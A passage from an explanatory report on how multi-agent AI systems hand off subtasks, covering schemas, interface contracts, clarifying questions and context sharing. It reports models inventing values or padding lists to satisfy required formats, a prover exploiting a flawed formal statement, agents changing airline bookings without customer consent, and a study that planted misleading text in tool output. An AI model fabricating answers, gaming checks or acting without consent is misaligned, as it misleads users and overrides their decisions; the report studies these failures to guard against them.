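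A typed interface also has to reach the subagent intact. When Srivastava and colleagues had orchestrators describe an input format to a coding subagent, some left out the name of a crucial field. They omitted it in 24 of 42 builds of an agent that reviewed documents for compliance, but in only 1 of 42 builds of an agent that processed customer calls. The written specification for the calls task had a section that named the field and explained how to decode it, while the compliance task's specification did not. This suggests that adding such a section would reduce the omissions.

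The orchestrators never lost the names of the *output* fields in this way. The finished agent broke the output rules in 25 builds, but passing on the names more reliably wouldn't have helped in any of them. In 19, the orchestrator hadn't asked the simulated customer for the names, and in the other six, the subagent received the names but made a mistake.

Srivastava and colleagues plan to give subagents the interface specification as a file, so that no model has to restate it. For the customer count, the program that runs the system could attach the schema to the leaf's call. The decomposer would supply the values but couldn't rename or drop a field by paraphrasing the schema.

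### Fields that must have a value

Strict schemas can also cause errors. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. In prose, GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When the answer had to include a sentiment from a fixed list, it made one up in all 40 trials. Ten of the 13 models did so every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in every trial and explained why in prose, which was honest but would have broken any program that required JSON.

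An "insufficient evidence" option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers, but the nine open-weight models still invented them in 60% to 100% of trials. Constrained decoding didn't help. In about 200 trials, five open-weight models never chose the option for the fields that described the reaction. The type of field also mattered. In a test with customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 always invented a value for the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a list, but in the free-text quotation field it wrote that no quotation was available.

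An integer field can't record doubt either. The schema for the customer count should therefore accept an empty value and include a text field for explaining the problem. The leaf could then report that it can't find the database or that "Q3" is unclear, but it wouldn't report a misreading of "active" that it hadn't detected.

Limits on the length of a list can backfire in a similar way. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to extract items from 558 real documents, and sometimes stated a minimum higher than the number of items in the document. Showing the minimum in the schema, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists with too many items from 34.5% to 55.4%. In one example, an email contained one request and the schema's minimum was three. The model returned the request, a sentence that wasn't a request, and "Thanks, Alan".

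Most of the padding was real text from the document, so about half of it passed a check that each item appeared in the source. Sending the error message back to the model, as some software does automatically, led to more padding. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of padded lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Adding a line saying that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more true items.

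A minimum list length meant to catch a misreading could hide it instead. Suppose the programmer remembers that 395 customers bought something last quarter and requires at least 390 identifiers. A leaf that has counted buyers from January to March returns 380 and fails the check. It might recheck the dates, but it might also add ten real accounts that bought nothing. The strongest models may do this less often. In one of Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 padded a list with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials.

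### Does a required format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) argued that overly strict formats could harm a model's reasoning. Later studies disagree about how large the effect is and where it comes from. Lee and colleagues compared free-form and structured answers to mathematics, science and logic problems. For six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it during decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy or improved when they were only asked for the format.

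*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse. Asking for JSON had little effect on three open-weight models, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in problem difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. The 2026 study used 200 grade-school arithmetic problems. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, but on competition mathematics, where asking for JSON alone lowered its score by about 9 points.

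*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) proposes that a format does harm when a problem is difficult enough to leave the model little spare capacity. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% without it to 52.5% with it. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku 4.5, but Fan's format required the model to write out its understanding of the problem, its approach and a verification of each step, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran out of space. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on problems from a mathematics competition, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 comparisons.

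Fan found, as did Lee and colleagues, that models recovered most of the lost accuracy if they reasoned freely and put the answer into the required format afterwards. A leaf that counts customers can easily do this by running its queries and checking the result before it writes any JSON. Working in this order won't change how the leaf interprets "active", but it removes most of the accuracy argument against using a schema.

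## What do interface contracts add?

A schema can require a list of account identifiers, but 640 identifiers of open accounts would satisfy it. To reject them, a program has to compare the answer with the company's records. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer developed a way to write down such comparisons for the programming language Eiffel and named it *design by contract*. He treated each call from one piece of software to another as an agreement between a client, which requests work, and a supplier, which does it.

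A *precondition* must hold when the call starts, and the client is responsible for it. A *postcondition* must hold when the call ends. The supplier is responsible for that, provided the precondition held. An *invariant* must hold both before and after every call. A banking program, for example, might have the invariant that a balance always equals deposits minus withdrawals. For a leaf that receives input *x* and returns output *y*, the contract is

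if P(*x*) holds, then Q(*x*, *y*) must hold,

where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A schema for the answer tests only *y*, while Q can test whether *y* is right for *x*.

The conditions also help locate a fault. If P fails, the decomposer sent a bad request. If P holds and Q fails, the leaf did the wrong task or did the right one badly. If both hold and the manager still gets a wrong figure, the fault lies in the contract or the plan.

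Most AI agents have no contract this explicit. According to *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a coding agent usually works under an implicit contract made up of its prompt, its permissions and its reviewers' habits.

### A contract for the customer count

Suppose the leaf returns a list of account identifiers, *S*, from the company's 1,000 accounts. The contract could be:

- **Precondition:** the start date is not after the end date, and the order records are complete up to 30 September.
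- **Postcondition 1:** every account in *S* has at least one purchase between 1 July and 30 September.
- **Postcondition 2:** no account outside *S* has a purchase between those dates.
- **Invariant:** the accounts and orders in the database are the same after the call as before it.

Only 410 accounts bought something in those months. If the leaf returns the 640 open accounts, at most 410 can meet the first postcondition, so at least 230 must fail it. If ten of the buyers had since closed their accounts, 240 would fail, and checking the second postcondition would reveal the ten missing buyers.

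The first postcondition isn't enough by itself. An empty list satisfies it, because it contains no account without a purchase. So does a correct list that a query cut off after 200 rows. Even the January-to-March list might pass, since all 380 customers on it could have bought something again in the summer. Checking the second postcondition would then reveal at least 30 missing accounts.

| List the leaf returns | Fewest identifiers that fail postcondition 1 | Fewest missing accounts under postcondition 2 |
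|---|---|---|
| 410 buyers, July to September (intended) | 0 | 0 |
| First 200 of those buyers | 0 | 210 |
| 380 buyers, January to March | 0 | 30 |
| 640 accounts open on 30 September | 230 | 0 |
| 655 accounts open on 31 March | 245 | 0 |

Only one list satisfies both postconditions. If the decomposer includes them in the instruction, the leaf is unlikely to count open accounts. If it keeps them for checking, the 230 failures will reveal the misreading.

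However, a program that checks both postconditions has to look up all 1,000 accounts, which is the leaf's whole job. A contract is more useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. For example, finding a delivery timetable that meets every driver's limits on hours may take a long search, but a program can check a finished timetable quickly.

### Which subtasks can have a contract?

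Interface contracts suit some kinds of work much better than others. In these invented examples, a program can check some of the answer, but rarely the most important part.

| Subtask | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up a delivery timetable | Every delivery appears once, and no driver exceeds the limit | Whether someone forgot to state a limit |
| Fix a software fault | The failing test now passes, and the other tests still do | Whether the tests cover the behaviour the user wanted |
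| Summarise a lease | Quotations appear in the lease, and the dates match | Whether the summary kept what matters to the tenant |
| Pick out the major complaints | Each complaint has a label from a fixed list | Whether the labels are right |
| Research a chip shortage | The sources exist and date from the right year | Whether the account of the causes is sound |

Partial checks can still catch some misreadings. When Anthropic's lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied 2021. Requiring every source to concern 2025 would have exposed that mistake, but it would not have caught a poor account of the right shortage.

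*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", a rule that lets a system delegate a subtask only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the subtask until the pieces suit an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated software test. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, does not test this design.

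The rule would work well for the customer count, but it's much less clear that splitting a judgment ever produces parts a program can verify. A lease summary breaks down into checkable facts and a choice of which facts to include, and that choice is still a judgment however finely the system divides the rest. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended research needs either workers the delegator trusts or expensive oversight, and that a subjective task such as designing a "compelling logo" typically needs repeated feedback from a person.

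Splitting also creates more handoffs, each with an instruction that a leaf could misread, and correct parts may not fit together. The revenue total and the customer count could each satisfy their own contract but cover different quarters, so the plan must also require both requests to have the same start and end dates.

### Turning requirements into checkable conditions

Someone who knew what the manager meant wrote the contract for the customer count. In an automated system, a model would have to write the contract from the user's request. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Signed but Not Safe*. Their study is mainly about tampering with messages between agents, but it includes runs without tampering.

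Each task required choosing values for three settings, such as those for an access grant or a payment, from a few whole numbers. The request contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences, background, and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. An orchestrator read the request and wrote a handoff for two workers and a merger. Each worker proposed some of the values, and the merger made the final decision. Both requirements could affect the result, but the one that Chen and colleagues tracked most closely always involved settings from both workers, so neither worker could satisfy it alone.

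The handoff was free text or JSON in some runs and a *manifest* in others. A manifest paired each requirement with an exact quotation from the request and a condition that code could evaluate. To take an invented example, an orchestrator might quote "Contractor access must not exceed 30 days" and add the condition "if contractor = 1, then days ≤ 30". Code discarded any item whose quotation wasn't in the request or whose condition was invalid, then checked the merger's decision against every remaining condition. If the decision failed, the merger could repair it once. If the repaired decision also failed, the system made no decision.

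The table shows the runs without interference, as percentages of 48 tasks for Qwen3-8B and 36 for each of the other models. The manifests are the signed ones, but the signature guards against tampering, so it matters little in these runs.

| Model and handoff | Correct decision | Decision that broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, free text | 37.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 43.8 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
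| Qwen3-8B, JSON and a model as checker | 35.4 | 18.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, manifest | 43.8 | 14.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, perfect manifest | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, JSON | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, manifest | 63.9 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| gemma-4-12b, JSON | 91.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| gemma-4-12b, manifest | 77.8 | 16.7 | 5.6 |

For Qwen3-8B, manifests cut the share of bad decisions from 56.2% to 14.6%, but the share of correct decisions didn't change. The system mostly caught bad decisions and then stopped without making another. With the other two models, which rarely broke a requirement when they used JSON, manifests did slightly worse because the code enforced conditions that the orchestrator had got wrong. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator also failed to produce a usable manifest for eight of the 36 tasks, partly because of an output-format problem.

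Code checked decisions more accurately than a model did. Of 61 first decisions by Qwen3-8B that broke a requirement, code caught 78.7%, while a model that saw the same manifest and decision caught 59.0%. Those decisions come from runs in which Chen and colleagues had planted misleading text in a tool's output, so the rates may differ in ordinary work. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attack, the model's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the code's.

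Code that evaluates a condition exactly can miss a violation only if the condition is wrong or absent. The researchers confirmed this by giving Qwen3-8B a perfect manifest, built from the true requirements, after which no bad decision got through. The errors that the checks had missed therefore came from extraction, when the orchestrator turned the request into conditions. Even with the perfect manifest, 39.6% of tasks ended without a decision, because rejecting bad work doesn't make the model produce good work.

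Many of the extraction errors look like misreadings. Of the 139 items that passed the code's first filter in the runs without interference, 54 were preferences that Qwen3-8B had recorded as mandatory. The quotation was accurate in each case, so an exact quotation can confirm where a condition came from without confirming that the model interpreted it correctly.

Chen and colleagues also tried checking the manifest itself. Their program stopped the task if, for example, a sentence with a word such as "must" had no matching condition, or if a supposedly mandatory condition came from a sentence without such a word. In the runs without interference, bad decisions fell to zero for Qwen3-8B and gemma-4-12b and to 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b. But it stopped 45.8% of requests for Qwen3-8B, 22.2% for gemma-4-12b and 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b. These results are a best case, because the word lists suited the sentence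 patterns in the generated requests, and real users phrase requirements in many other ways.

All three models are small, and the study didn't test any company's strongest model. A stronger orchestrator would probably extract requirements more accurately, but it would probably also make fewer mistakes with plain JSON, which would leave less for the manifest to fix.

### Enforcing a condition before an action

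A postcondition is checked after an action, so it can't prevent an irreversible one. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that enforces preconditions on an agent's tools. The programmer defines the possible states of a conversation and the tools allowed in each. At every turn, the library offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state and blocks any other call before it takes effect.

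Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The airline's policy told the agent to describe any change to a booking and get the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. When the simulated customers were cooperative, the standard agent followed the rule. Sikaroudi then had the customers push back the first time the agent asked, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and say "yes" only if it asked again. The standard agent then changed a booking without a "yes" in 29 of 128 task-runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, while the agent that used Concordat never did.

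That zero was guaranteed, because the library unlocked the booking tools when a customer's message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and Sikaroudi counted violations with the same keyword test. The standard agent's failures are better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of the changes and found only two that might count as consent. In both, the customer had said "go ahead".

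Enforcement had no clear effect on the number of tasks the agents completed. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the Concordat agent passed 105 task-runs and the standard agent passed 112. With GPT-4.1, after Sikaroudi added instructions on how to handle pushback, the Concordat agent passed 22 tasks and the standard agent passed 20. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Checking the final booking would have missed most of the violations. In the first set of runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave full marks to eight of them because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

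To enforce the rule, Sikaroudi had to define "explicit confirmation" in code. The keyword test rejects "go ahead" and, as Sikaroudi points out, accepts "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button instead, which leaves much less to interpret.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Formal mathematics comes closest to a perfect contract. The theorem statement acts as the postcondition, and Lean can check a proof against it completely. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines the steps from a problem in ordinary language to a verified proof, and finds mathematical certainty at only one of them. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel can't detect whether the person or model who wrote that statement left out a hypothesis, or allowed only natural numbers where the problem meant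 all integers.

In a well-known case from November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, number 124, to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, confirmed in an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had posed. But Erdős had posed two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two collections in 1997. The proof did not seem to apply to the harder version, from a 1996 paper.

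Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind in 1997 but written it down wrongly. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, also thought that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. If so, the Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote but not what he meant.

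The Lean version came from the public library of formal problem statements that *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes. It had a separate flaw, an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not need it. Problem 480 seems to have involved a plainer mistake. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

Such errors are fairly common, even after careful review. An audit of 100 statements from the library found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven changed the meaning slightly but were at least as hard as the originals, four couldn't be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could let a system succeed without proving what people wanted. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians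 spent ten months writing 50 Lean statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven more cases, the models found that the published paper had left out a usually trivial assumption that its theorem needed to be true.

Not all of these are misreadings. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 errors that contributors have fixed, and at least 83% of them arose even though the source was clear. (Browning and colleagues count 511 fixes in the same library, so the two papers may define a fix differently.) Other errors resemble the confusion over "active". Browning and colleagues found that authors often rely on conventions that experts know but a paper doesn't state. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean several things, and the paper doesn't always make clear which.

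Models can also write the formal statements. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed, but human reviewers judged that at least 54 of those (27%) didn't state the original claim. One original claim was that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the "inverse" of any matrix that doesn't have one as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but lacks the identity, which makes the translated statement false, though one of the three reviewers gave it ten out of ten.

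Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the study's test of meaning. The messages helped the agent write valid Lean, which is somewhat like helping a model call working on a subtask produce output that fits a schema.

Newer models seem much better at this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced well-formed statements at least 94% of the time without any tools. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review by two other model runs found only four real errors among those 54. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the overall error rates of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are unknown.

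### Does a contract only move the problem?

Somebody has to derive a contract from ordinary language, so the contract can contain the misreading it was meant to catch. Suppose a model that has seen only "Count the active customers in Q3" writes the conditions for the list. It might require every listed account to be open on 30 September and every unlisted account to be closed. The 640 identifiers would then pass both conditions, and the manager would see the answer marked as verified. A model checker that lacks the manager's remarks has the same weakness, and *Signed but Not Safe* reported a similar problem when code enforced wrongly extracted requirements.

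An interface contract commits the system to one reading of an instruction, in a short text that a person can inspect before any work begins. The manager can read "at least one purchase between 1 July and 30 September" in a few seconds and see whether it's right. Unlike the word "active", this condition leaves little room for interpretation.

Early inspection can also save a lot of work. The agents of Lu and colleagues proved a narrower theorem than intended because they had introduced the extra assumption in the first round, and many later results relied on it. Lu and colleagues describe such mistakes as taking the most work to correct. The agents also replaced a claim about chains of every finite length with one about what happens as chains grow without limit. They found the right route only after the researchers, who had been reading the blueprint, pointed out that the definition was wrong.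 Once someone had identified an unintended statement, the agents could do most of the repairs themselves.

A contract written in advance also can't be adjusted to fit the answer. In 2026, people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and a formal proof confirmed it against a statement that was already in the *Formal Conjectures* library. A decomposer can get some of the same protection by finalizing the contract before it sees the leaf's answer.

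But inspection works only if the inspector can spot the errors. Experts had reviewed all 50 statements from the *Annals*, and 11 were still wrong. A condition about purchases is much easier to state than research mathematics, but a manager may be unable to read the code that enforces the condition. If a model translates the code back into English for the manager, that translation could be wrong too.

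Trying a contract on small cases can help. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests and supporting facts that check whether definitions behave as expected. Automated provers also regularly attempt the open problems, and most of the proofs and disproofs they find reveal badly stated problems. The decomposer could also try the customer-count contract on planted accounts, like those that test a leaf's reading. It could also usefully check whether a worthless answer passes. If the decomposer had swapped the two dates and the contract lacked the precondition, no purchase could fall between the dates, and an empty list would satisfy the whole contract.

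All this takes time, and somebody who knows the intended reading has to do at least part of it. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, software wrote 18 of the Lean statements, and one of the researchers checked each against the original problem. That effort is reasonable for a benchmark that many people will use, but a manager who asks a single question probably won't inspect 20 contracts to get the answer. If the company reuses a contract every quarter and the inspection missed a mistake in it, the company will approve the wrong customers every time.

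## Would clarifying questions or more context prevent misreading?

A manager who won't inspect 20 contracts may still answer a question. If the leaf had asked whether "active" meant that an account was open or that the customer had bought something, the decomposer could have answered at once, because it had the manager's remark in its context. It could also have sent the leaf the whole conversation, so that the leaf had no need to ask. Either remedy could give the leaf the missing context, but asking depends on noticing the ambiguity, and sending the whole conversation makes the leaf's work harder to check.

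### When is a question worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that the leaf misreads its instruction, *D* the damage a misreading does, and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer is sure to settle the matter, a question is worth asking when

*p* × *D* > *c*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrong average costs the company $50 in rework and a question takes up $2 of the manager's time. If the leaf gives the open-account reading a probability of 0.7 and acts on it, the estimated chance of error is 30%. The expected damage is then $15, well above the $2 for asking the manager. The decomposer can answer for perhaps two cents of computing, so asking it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 0.04%.

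A misreading does more damage if later steps reuse the count, and none if every reading gives the same count. A question is also worth less if the answer may not resolve the doubt. If the answer resolves it only 60% of the time, asking the manager prevents $9 of expected damage instead of $15. If leaves misread one instruction in 200, asking the manager about each of 20 subtasks costs $40 in total and prevents at most $5 of expected damage. Leaves should therefore ask the manager only about doubtful instructions, which requires them to recognise which instructions are doubtful.

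The rule's weak point is that the leaf has to estimate *p* from its own context. If the open-account reading is the only one it considers, its estimate might be 0.01%, which puts the expected damage at half a cent. It then returns 640 rather than spend even two cents on a question. A leaf asks when it finds more than one plausible reading, but a context gap can keep it from finding the intended one. Telling the leaf to be more careful helps little, because the instruction looks clear without the manager's remark.

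### Silent assumptions

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested an easier case, in which the prompt told agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. They had GPT-4o make three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems, by removing the goal, removing constraints or replacing precise terms with vague ones. For example, "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'."

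With that prompt, the 11 agents asked questions in their first replies that covered between 77% and 87% of the key points experts had listed. *AM-BENCH* found that agents ask much less often when they aren't told to. Even with the prompt, the most common failure in a first reply was a silent assumption, where the agent picked a likely reading and wrote the code without mentioning any other. CodeLlama-70B, for instance, took "organize" to mean sorting in ascending order and went ahead.

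Li and colleagues describe two other failures. Some agents asked questions too general to help, such as whether the user could provide more details. Others invented a constraint and announced it, for example by saying they would assume the data was already sorted. An announced assumption can be as wrong as a silent one, but a person reading the log could spot it.

Agents found it harder to ask useful questions than to ask questions at all. In longer conversations, they recovered between 39% (CodeLlama-70B) and 95% (GPT5-Coder) of the missing details. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message. A GPT-4o judge checked 200 exchanges from two of the strongest agents, GPT5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that 111 of the questions didn't effectively ask for the missing information.

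The simulated user answered from a script. If a question matched nothing in the script, the simulated user replied that it had no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard practice. A decomposer might well answer a vague question the same way, and the leaf would then act on its misreading with a false assurance that nothing was missing.

The right answers to clarifying questions can help a great deal. GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems when it worked from the unclear versions and 89% once it had the missing information. Li and colleagues had deliberately removed information needed to solve the problems, so this gap is far larger than ordinary instructions would produce.

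A model that asks a user for clarification may stop asking when it is part of a pipeline. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o ambiguous travel and trading requests. On its own, it always asked for clarification. They also made it the first agent in a pipeline, either as a planner that sent an itinerary to four booking agents or as a parser that sent orders to two execution agents. It never asked in three runs of each of four scenarios. It picked one of several Springfields, confused Rhode Island with Rhodes, turned a general request for ARK funds into specific ticker symbols, and treated an unspecified trade as an order to buy.

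The later agents show why a leaf agent that sees only one plausible reading doesn't ask for clarification. In two of the scenarios, they had enough information to notice the ambiguity and still didn't ask. Huang and colleagues left the later agents in the other two scenarios out of the count because the messages those agents received no longer gave them grounds to ask. In the Springfield scenario, for example, once a planner has picked a Springfield, a booking agent sees only a town and some dates.

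The experiment was small and used only GPT-4o, an older model. The prompts didn't mention asking questions, and each agent could send only one message, so we can't tell whether the pipeline discouraged questions or GPT-4o was following a prompt to produce an itinerary.

Huang and colleagues also report that performance was worst when tasks were moderately ambiguous. That finding seems to rest on a different experiment, in which an allocator divided a market-research report among three workers and GPT-5 scored how much work they duplicated. However, the moderately ambiguous request needed only two workers, so the duplication may be due more to the spare worker than to the ambiguity.

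### A clarifier between the agents

Clarifying questions would be more reliable if they didn't depend on the leaf detecting its own uncertainty. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small separate model that reads each message between agents and can ask about it before the next agent acts. They first audited 824 logs from multi-agent systems. Annotators labelled each message, with an agreement score of 0.84, and sorted the errors into four types. The last column below comes from later tests of AgentAsk and gives the share of its questions after which it judged that no further question was needed.

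| Error type | What goes wrong at the handoff | Share of errors (%) | Settled by one question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong value, fact or format goes forward as if it were right | 36.8 | 75.4 |
| Data gap | A needed detail, such as a unit or a special case, is missing | 29.1 | 82.5 |
| Referential drift | A name, pronoun or symbol stops referring to the same thing | 27.3 | 58.3 |
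| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent whose role doesn't suit it | 6.8 | 49.5 |

Misreadings would mostly fall under referential drift, or under data gaps when the next agent fills in a default. Those two types make up 56.4% of the errors, but they also include slips and omissions, so 56.4% isn't the rate of misreading. In one example of referential drift, a word problem gives the numbers of Easter eggs that Tank and Emma found in two rounds. An agent stopped labelling the rounds and wrote that Tank's second total was 20 less than *Emma's* first. AgentAsk asked whether "20 less" compared Tank's own two rounds, and the agent corrected the equation.

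At each handoff, AgentAsk receives the user's request or the current subgoal, the message, the identities of the sender and receiver, and some of their recent exchange. It first decides whether to ask a question. If so, it writes one short question to either the sender or the receiver.

Lin and colleagues trained it in two stages. It first learned to copy a stronger model's decisions, including decisions to say nothing. It then practised on tasks, gaining a point for a question that needed no follow-up, losing a point for one that did, and getting nothing for staying silent. It also lost points for asking too often and gained some for keeping to the required format and for a correct final answer. In effect, it learned from experience when a question is worth asking, without having to estimate *p* and *D* separately.

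Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent frameworks running on GPT-4o-mini raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points across tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In the three frameworks with detailed cost figures, it added 3% to 10% to the cost and up to 19% to the running time. When GPT-5 asked the clarifying questions instead, accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but the extra cost was 18% to 44%. The abstract reports a gain of up to 4.69% for less than 10% extra cost, which combines the accuracy gain from using GPT-5 with the lower cost of the other clarifier.

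These results are encouraging, but they don't show that AgentAsk would have caught the 640. In another example, a problem says that a student read a quarter of the *remaining* pages, and an agent took a quarter of the whole book. AgentAsk could catch that mistake because it had the full problem for comparison. The manager's definition of "active" came up earlier in a conversation, so a clarifier that received only the latest request and the decomposer's instruction couldn't have checked the instruction against it. Some of the gain may also come from having a second model review each message, whether or not it asks anything. And a question that needed no follow-up may still have been answered incorrectly.

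### Sharing the full trace

If subagents can't be relied on to ask clarifying questions, the decomposer could pass on all the context it has. Yan (2025) argues for this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a post on the blog of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Yan's hypothetical example, a system has to build a clone of *Flappy Bird*, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent is told to build "a moving game background with green pipes and hit boxes" and produces one that looks like *Super Mario Bros.* Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original. *Super Mario Bros.* also has green pipes, so the first subagent has misread its instruction in the strict sense.

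Yan argues that re-anchoring, which means giving a later call the original request again, isn't enough in a real product. The request usually emerges over several messages, the decomposer has often looked things up before dividing the work, and any of those details could affect what a subtask means. The manager's request, for example, contains the words "active" and "third quarter" but not their definitions. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces, meaning the complete record of messages and actions.

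Subagents that run at the same time can make conflicting choices even when they have full traces of earlier work. Each sees the same history but not what the others are doing, so the bird and the background may still come out in different styles. Yan calls these choices implicit decisions and prefers a single agent that does everything in sequence. For tasks too long for one context, he suggests using a model to condense the history into key details and decisions, but says this is hard to get right. Condensing the history also adds another handoff, and the summary could easily leave out what "active" meant.

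Yan also describes misreading between models in real coding tools, many of which in 2024 had a large model explain an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because of very slight ambiguities in the explanation. Yan gives no count of these errors, but says that by 2025 a single model more often did both jobs.

Many builders instead send each leaf only a detailed brief. Anthropic's engineers moved to longer briefs after their short instructions led subagents to research different years. For the customer count, the brief could be a single sentence: "Count the accounts with at least one purchase between 1 July and 30 September; we will divide revenue for the same dates by this number." That gives the leaf everything it needs from the conversation. It also saves tokens, since sending a 50,000-token conversation to 20 leaves would have them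 read a million tokens in total, most of them irrelevant to the leaf reading them.

With a brief, the decomposer has to recognise which remarks matter, and writers are poor judges of what their readers lack. A full trace removes the need for that judgement, but the leaf must then find two short remarks among everything else and see that they apply. A brief works best when the question is narrow. Yan notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at the time usually asked its subagents only to answer questions, because they lacked the context to do more.

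### What changed by 2026

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs had begun to work at Cognition. In the most successful ones, only one agent writes code while others advise or review. Yan still doubts that many agents writing at once can work well, but no longer treats shared context as always best.

Code review is the clearest exception. A second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition found that the review works best when the reviewer starts with none of the coding agent's context. A reviewer with a short context can concentrate on the code, and it may question a choice that the coding agent accepted because the user had asked for it.

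That is a good way to find a security hole, since the code contains the evidence. It works less well for misreadings, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the user's remarks is likely to misread the task the same way. Cognition partly compensates by having the coding agent, which has the user's instructions, decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on.

Cognition also has a "manager" Devin that divides large jobs among other Devins. It tended to write overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when it didn't know the code well. Agents also wrongly assumed that their subagents had the same information they did, much as the decomposer wrote "active" as though the leaf had followed the conversation. Subagents didn't pass messages back for the rest of the team by default. Yan says each problem took dedicated work to fix and that the company was still improving on all of them.

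Knowing when and what to ask was also a problem when Cognition let a cheaper model, SWE-1.5, consult a stronger one. SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at either. The company got better results by sending the stronger model the full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" and letting it work out what mattered. These are one company's reports on its own products, without controlled comparisons, but the systems are in daily use.

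A small piece of evidence also counts against sharing more context. In the market-research experiment by Huang and colleagues, workers who could read both the user's request and the allocator's instructions duplicated more work than workers who had only the instructions. This may be because workers who see the whole job drift into parts assigned to others.

### Does a second model do better with the full trace?

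*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on 500 tasks in which one model started to fix a software fault and another took over partway through. The two pairs of models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model received the full trace, a summary written by either model, or no trace. It always had the original task and the files as the first model had left them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven possible switch points.

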